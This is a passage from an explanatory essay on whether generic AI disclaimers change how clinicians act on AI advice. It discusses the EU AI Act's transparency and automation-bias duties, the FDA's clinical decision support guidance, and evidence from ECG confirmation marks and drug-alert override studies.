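The second half has better support, because some disclaimers already varied with the case. GPT-4 Turbo included one for 34% of all mammograms but 52% of those with the most suspicious features. However, this pattern indicates how serious a finding might be, which doesn't necessarily mean the finding is wrong.

It is unclear whether any of these disclaimers change behaviour. Reis calls the evidence inconclusive, citing one study in which disclaimers had minimal effect on users and another in which participants who heard one were more likely to contact a health professional. That is the right outcome for a patient, but it doesn't show how health professionals themselves treat AI advice.

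### What the EU AI Act requires

The European Union's AI Act places duties on the makers of "high-risk" AI systems ("providers") and on the organisations or people who use them ("deployers"). Most AI in medical devices is high-risk. The law firm Taylor Wessing's *AI-enabled medical devices and IVDs confirmed as high-risk* explains that a device qualifies if European device law requires an outside body to assess it, as it does for most diagnostic imaging and decision-support software with AI. A general chatbot that its maker does not offer for medical use would probably not qualify, even if many doctors use it.

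Article 13 requires instructions for use to include the system's purpose, the accuracy it reached in testing, with the metrics, and any known circumstances that could lower that accuracy or create risks to health, according to the text on the European Commission's *Article 13* page. Where appropriate, the instructions must also give the system's performance for particular groups of people. A sentence such as "AI can make mistakes" would not meet these requirements, because it contains none of this information.

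Article 13 requires much more detailed information than a general warning, but that information may not reach the person making the decision. It is meant for deployers, which are often hospitals. A radiologist could use a tool for years without seeing its instructions because the procurement department has them. Even radiologists who see the information may find it hard to use, as those in the Dutch lung-scan study found the tool's stated probabilities.

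Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires makers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively. The version on the European Commission's *Article 14* page includes a duty to help the people overseeing a system remember that they may trust its output too readily, which it calls automation bias. Laux and Ruschemeier (2025) write in *Automation Bias in the AI Act* that, to their knowledge, this is the first rule of EU law to name a cognitive bias.

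ChatGPT's warning may not meet even this duty, because it is about the system's mistakes, whereas Article 14 is about the user's tendency to accept them. A sentence such as "people often accept this software's suggestions without checking" would fit Article 14 better. In Skitka's flight simulation, crews who had a lesson on this tendency followed fewer wrong directives, while the word "Verify" made no significant difference. The lawmakers may therefore have chosen the better subject for a warning. But the crews had their lesson minutes before the task, which is very different from seeing a notice on the screen for months.

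A maker could argue that a notice about automation bias satisfies that one duty, especially since the Act asks only for what is "appropriate and proportionate". The notice would not satisfy the rest of Article 14, which requires that the overseer be able to understand the system's limits, interpret its output, disregard or reverse it and, where appropriate, stop the system.

Laux and Ruschemeier criticise the awareness duty because it requires makers to enable awareness of automation bias, not to reduce the bias itself, and awareness may not be enough. They also object that the duty falls on the maker, who has little control over causes such as the organisation where people work and their own motivation. For example, a hospital that gives a radiologist an hour to read forty scans has created much of the risk, but Article 14's awareness duty does not apply to the hospital. The Act does separately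 require deployers to assign oversight to people with the necessary skills.

They also expect the duty to be hard to enforce, because proving that someone over-relied on a system usually requires knowing what the right decision was. This is easier in medicine than in some fields, since a biopsy can show that a scan reading was wrong. But a wrong decision that matches wrong advice doesn't prove automation bias. In the Madrid consultations, doctors who could not see the AI's wrong diagnosis still reached it 40% of the time. A regulator would need a comparison across many cases, which few hospitals could supply.

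Neither article yet applies to medical devices. The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), an amendment adopted in July 2026, postpones the original Act's date for AI in products such as medical devices by a year, to 2 August 2028. Systems already on the market by then are covered only if their design changes significantly afterwards, except that those intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030. A hospital could therefore keep using an older tool with only its present warning well after 2028.

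The requirements may also shrink before they take effect. Under the amendment, the European Commission can limit AI Act duties where device law already gives equivalent protection. Taylor Wessing notes a Commission proposal from December 2025 that would make device law the main framework and apply the AI Act to devices only to a limited extent. The amendment has already softened a general duty on training. Makers and deployers previously had to ensure that staff had sufficient understanding of AI, and now have to take measures to help staff develop that understanding.

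### What the US guidance asks for

In the United States, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates medical devices, but the 21st Century Cures Act of 2016 exempts some software that supports clinical decisions. The law firm Cooley's *Automation Bias and Clinical Practice* (2026) describes the FDA's revised guidance on the exemption, issued on 6 January 2026. The FDA replaced that version on 29 January. According to the transcript in Innolitics' *2026 FDA Guidance* (2026), exempt software must meet four criteria. It must not analyse medical images or signals, it must work with medical information, and it must support a health professional with recommendations. The professional must also be able to review the basis for a recommendation independently, so that they do not rely primarily on the recommendation.

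Software that reads mammograms or heart tracings fails the first criterion, so it stays under FDA oversight whatever warnings it carries. The fourth criterion matters for tools that work from text, including chatbots for clinicians.

A general warning alone would not meet it, because "do not rely on this answer" does not give a clinician the information needed to review the recommendation. According to the law firm Frier Levitt, the FDA recommends that the software or its labelling describe the intended use, the patient population, the required inputs and how the makers developed and validated the algorithm. The summary by CITI Program, a US training provider, also lists known limitations and details of the individual case, such as missing or unusual inputs and the patient-specific factors the software used.

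Most of that information is the same for every patient, so it has some of the weakness of a general warning, but the details of the case can help a clinician tell a sound recommendation from a poor one. In the dermatology experiment by Chanda and colleagues, physicians rarely gave up a correct answer when the AI's citations did not seem to support its wrong answer, but often did when a citation seemed supportive. Showing the basis for advice can protect against mistakes, but a wrong answer with a convincing basis may be more persuasive than one given without any basis.

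The FDA also takes account of working conditions. CITI Program reports that software for critical, time-sensitive decisions generally does not meet the fourth criterion, because clinicians lack the time to review the basis for its recommendations, a problem the agency links to automation bias. A commentary in the National Law Review notes that the FDA will also consider the level of automation. This approach fits the evidence on attention better than any warning wording could, since a busy clinician may know she should check the advice but still not do so. However, Covington's *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026) notes that the FDA has not settled which decisions count as time-critical.

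Elsewhere the FDA relies heavily on review by the clinician. Where only one option is clinically appropriate, it does not intend to enforce device rules against software that recommends just that option, provided the software meets the other conditions. One example in the Innolitics transcript is software that turns a radiologist's findings into a draft report with a specific diagnostic recommendation, for a professional to review, revise and finalise. That is a reasonable account of how review should work, but it is less likely to match practice, given how often physicians in experiments have accepted wrong diagnoses after forming correct ones themselves.

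The guidance is not binding. A tool that fails the criteria is still legal, but it counts as a device, so the FDA can require evidence about its safety and effectiveness. Covington also notes that the guidance covers only tools for health professionals and does not specifically address AI. The criteria were not written for consumer chatbots, even when a doctor uses one to ask about a patient.

### The case for keeping a warning that changes nothing

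There would be reasons to keep general warnings even if a large trial found that they had no effect on how often clinicians followed wrong advice.

A general warning may still help clinicians make choices that these experiments do not measure. A doctor who knows that a system makes mistakes can decide not to use it for a particular kind of problem, tell a patient that AI contributed to the diagnosis, or ask the hospital how often the system has been wrong. A new user may need the warning to make these choices, even if a regular user does not.

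Honesty is another reason to include a warning, whether or not it changes what clinicians do. A chatbot's fluent answer can make it seem more reliable than its maker knows it to be, and the maker has some duty to correct that impression. But this argument supports saying more than the usual "can make mistakes", which is true however often the system is wrong. If a maker has measured the error rate for a task, publishing only that warning is accurate but not very candid.

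The third reason is that a warning makes responsibility clear. Reis says that physicians remain legally liable for patient outcomes whether or not they used AI, and that those who rely on inaccurate chatbot output risk malpractice claims. A warning doesn't create that liability, and doctors are better off knowing about it before they make an error.

The objection is that the warning then mainly serves the maker. The maker knows that some answers will be wrong and that some clinicians will follow them, adds a warning that does not prevent this, and can point to it when a patient is harmed. The clinician takes the blame for missing an error that the warning did not help them find. Reminders of responsibility don't seem to make people much more careful either, judging by the recruitment experiment by Kupfer and colleagues.

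Johannes Walter, a researcher at the ZEW economic research institute, makes a similar complaint about human oversight in general. He says in IAPP's *EU AI Act shines light on human oversight needs* that too many people treat it as a panacea and stop worrying about the AI once somebody is overseeing it.

The objection is strong when a warning replaces other protections, but it gives little reason to remove the warning. Deleting ChatGPT's warning would not make any patient safer or move liability away from the doctor. The harm comes when a maker or hospital counts the warning as a safeguard. A hospital assessing the risk of a diagnostic chatbot might assume that warned clinicians will catch its mistakes, and so decide not to test it on the hospital's own patients or give clinicians time to check its advice. On the present evidence, the hospital should assume that a general warning prevents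 few errors, and justify using the chatbot without relying on the warning.

Keeping a useless warning also has a small downside, because it takes up space where a more specific warning could go. A maker that knows its software often misses a certain kind of fracture could say so on the screen instead.

### Heart tracings and routine alerts

Hospitals have used cautions on automated output for decades, though nobody set this up as a test of whether the cautions work. Makers of electrocardiographs have long asked for a physician to review each computer interpretation, and a machine such as the MAC 5000 can print "Unconfirmed" on a tracing until one has. Clinicians still accept some wrong interpretations. In the atrial fibrillation study cited by *Black Box Warning*, they accepted the mistaken reading in about a quarter of cases, and some patients received unnecessary drug treatment as a result.

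This shows that harmful errors persist where cautions are routine. It does not show that the cautions are useless, because there was no comparison with tracings that lacked them. Clinicians rejected the mistaken reading in the other cases, and the caution may have contributed to that. It is also uncertain how many of those tracings carried the word "Unconfirmed".

The mark could be more useful than a chatbot's warning because it disappears once a physician has confirmed the reading. A second doctor who sees it therefore learns that nobody has confirmed that particular reading, whereas a warning that stays under every chatbot answer doesn't help a reader tell one answer from another. But an emergency doctor may have to start treatment before anyone has confirmed the reading, and then she learns nothing new from the mark.

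Studies of electronic prescribing alerts provide evidence about how clinicians respond to repeated warnings. *Overriding of Drug Safety Alerts in Computerized Physician Order Entry* (van der Sijs, Aarts and colleagues, 2006) reviewed earlier studies and found that clinicians overrode 49% to 96% of drug safety alerts. *Effects of workload, work complexity, and repeated alerts on alert fatigue in a clinical decision support system* (Ancker, Edwards and colleagues, 2017) found that the likelihood of accepting a reminder fell by 30% with each additional reminder in the same encounter. Clinicians were also less likely to accept reminders when more of them were repeats.

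These figures are often used to predict how doctors will respond to AI warnings. Doctors who dismiss most alerts about a specific drug and patient may plausibly ignore a warning that never changes, but overriding an alert doesn't mean they failed to notice it. Many alerts are irrelevant to the patient, so a doctor who reads one and overrides it may be right. Ancker and colleagues also found no evidence that clinicians became less responsive over time to a newly introduced alert, which fits poorly with the simplest account of habituation. Repeating an alert within a visit or for the same patient may matter more than months of exposure.

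An alert also interrupts the doctor and usually needs a click, so the software records the response. A fixed line of warning text needs no response, so there is no record when a clinician ignores it. The fixed line is probably easier to ignore, but override rates for alerts can't show how much easier.

The medical students in the prescribing experiment by Lyell and colleagues followed most of the false alerts, while practising clinicians override most of the alerts they see. The students had read that the alerts were highly accurate, whereas working doctors have learned from experience that many are not worth following. The groups differ in other ways, but the contrast fits the evidence that people adjust more to errors they see than to a statement that errors happen. If so, clinicians may grow wary of a poor AI system without being warned, but a warning may not stop them from trusting a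 good one. The remaining danger would be that they follow the good system's rare mistakes.

As of early October 2026, no field study appears to have measured how a general AI warning affects clinicians' decisions. A hospital could start by comparing decisions before and after a maker changes the warning's wording, but makers often update the model at the same time, which would make it hard to tell which change caused any difference.
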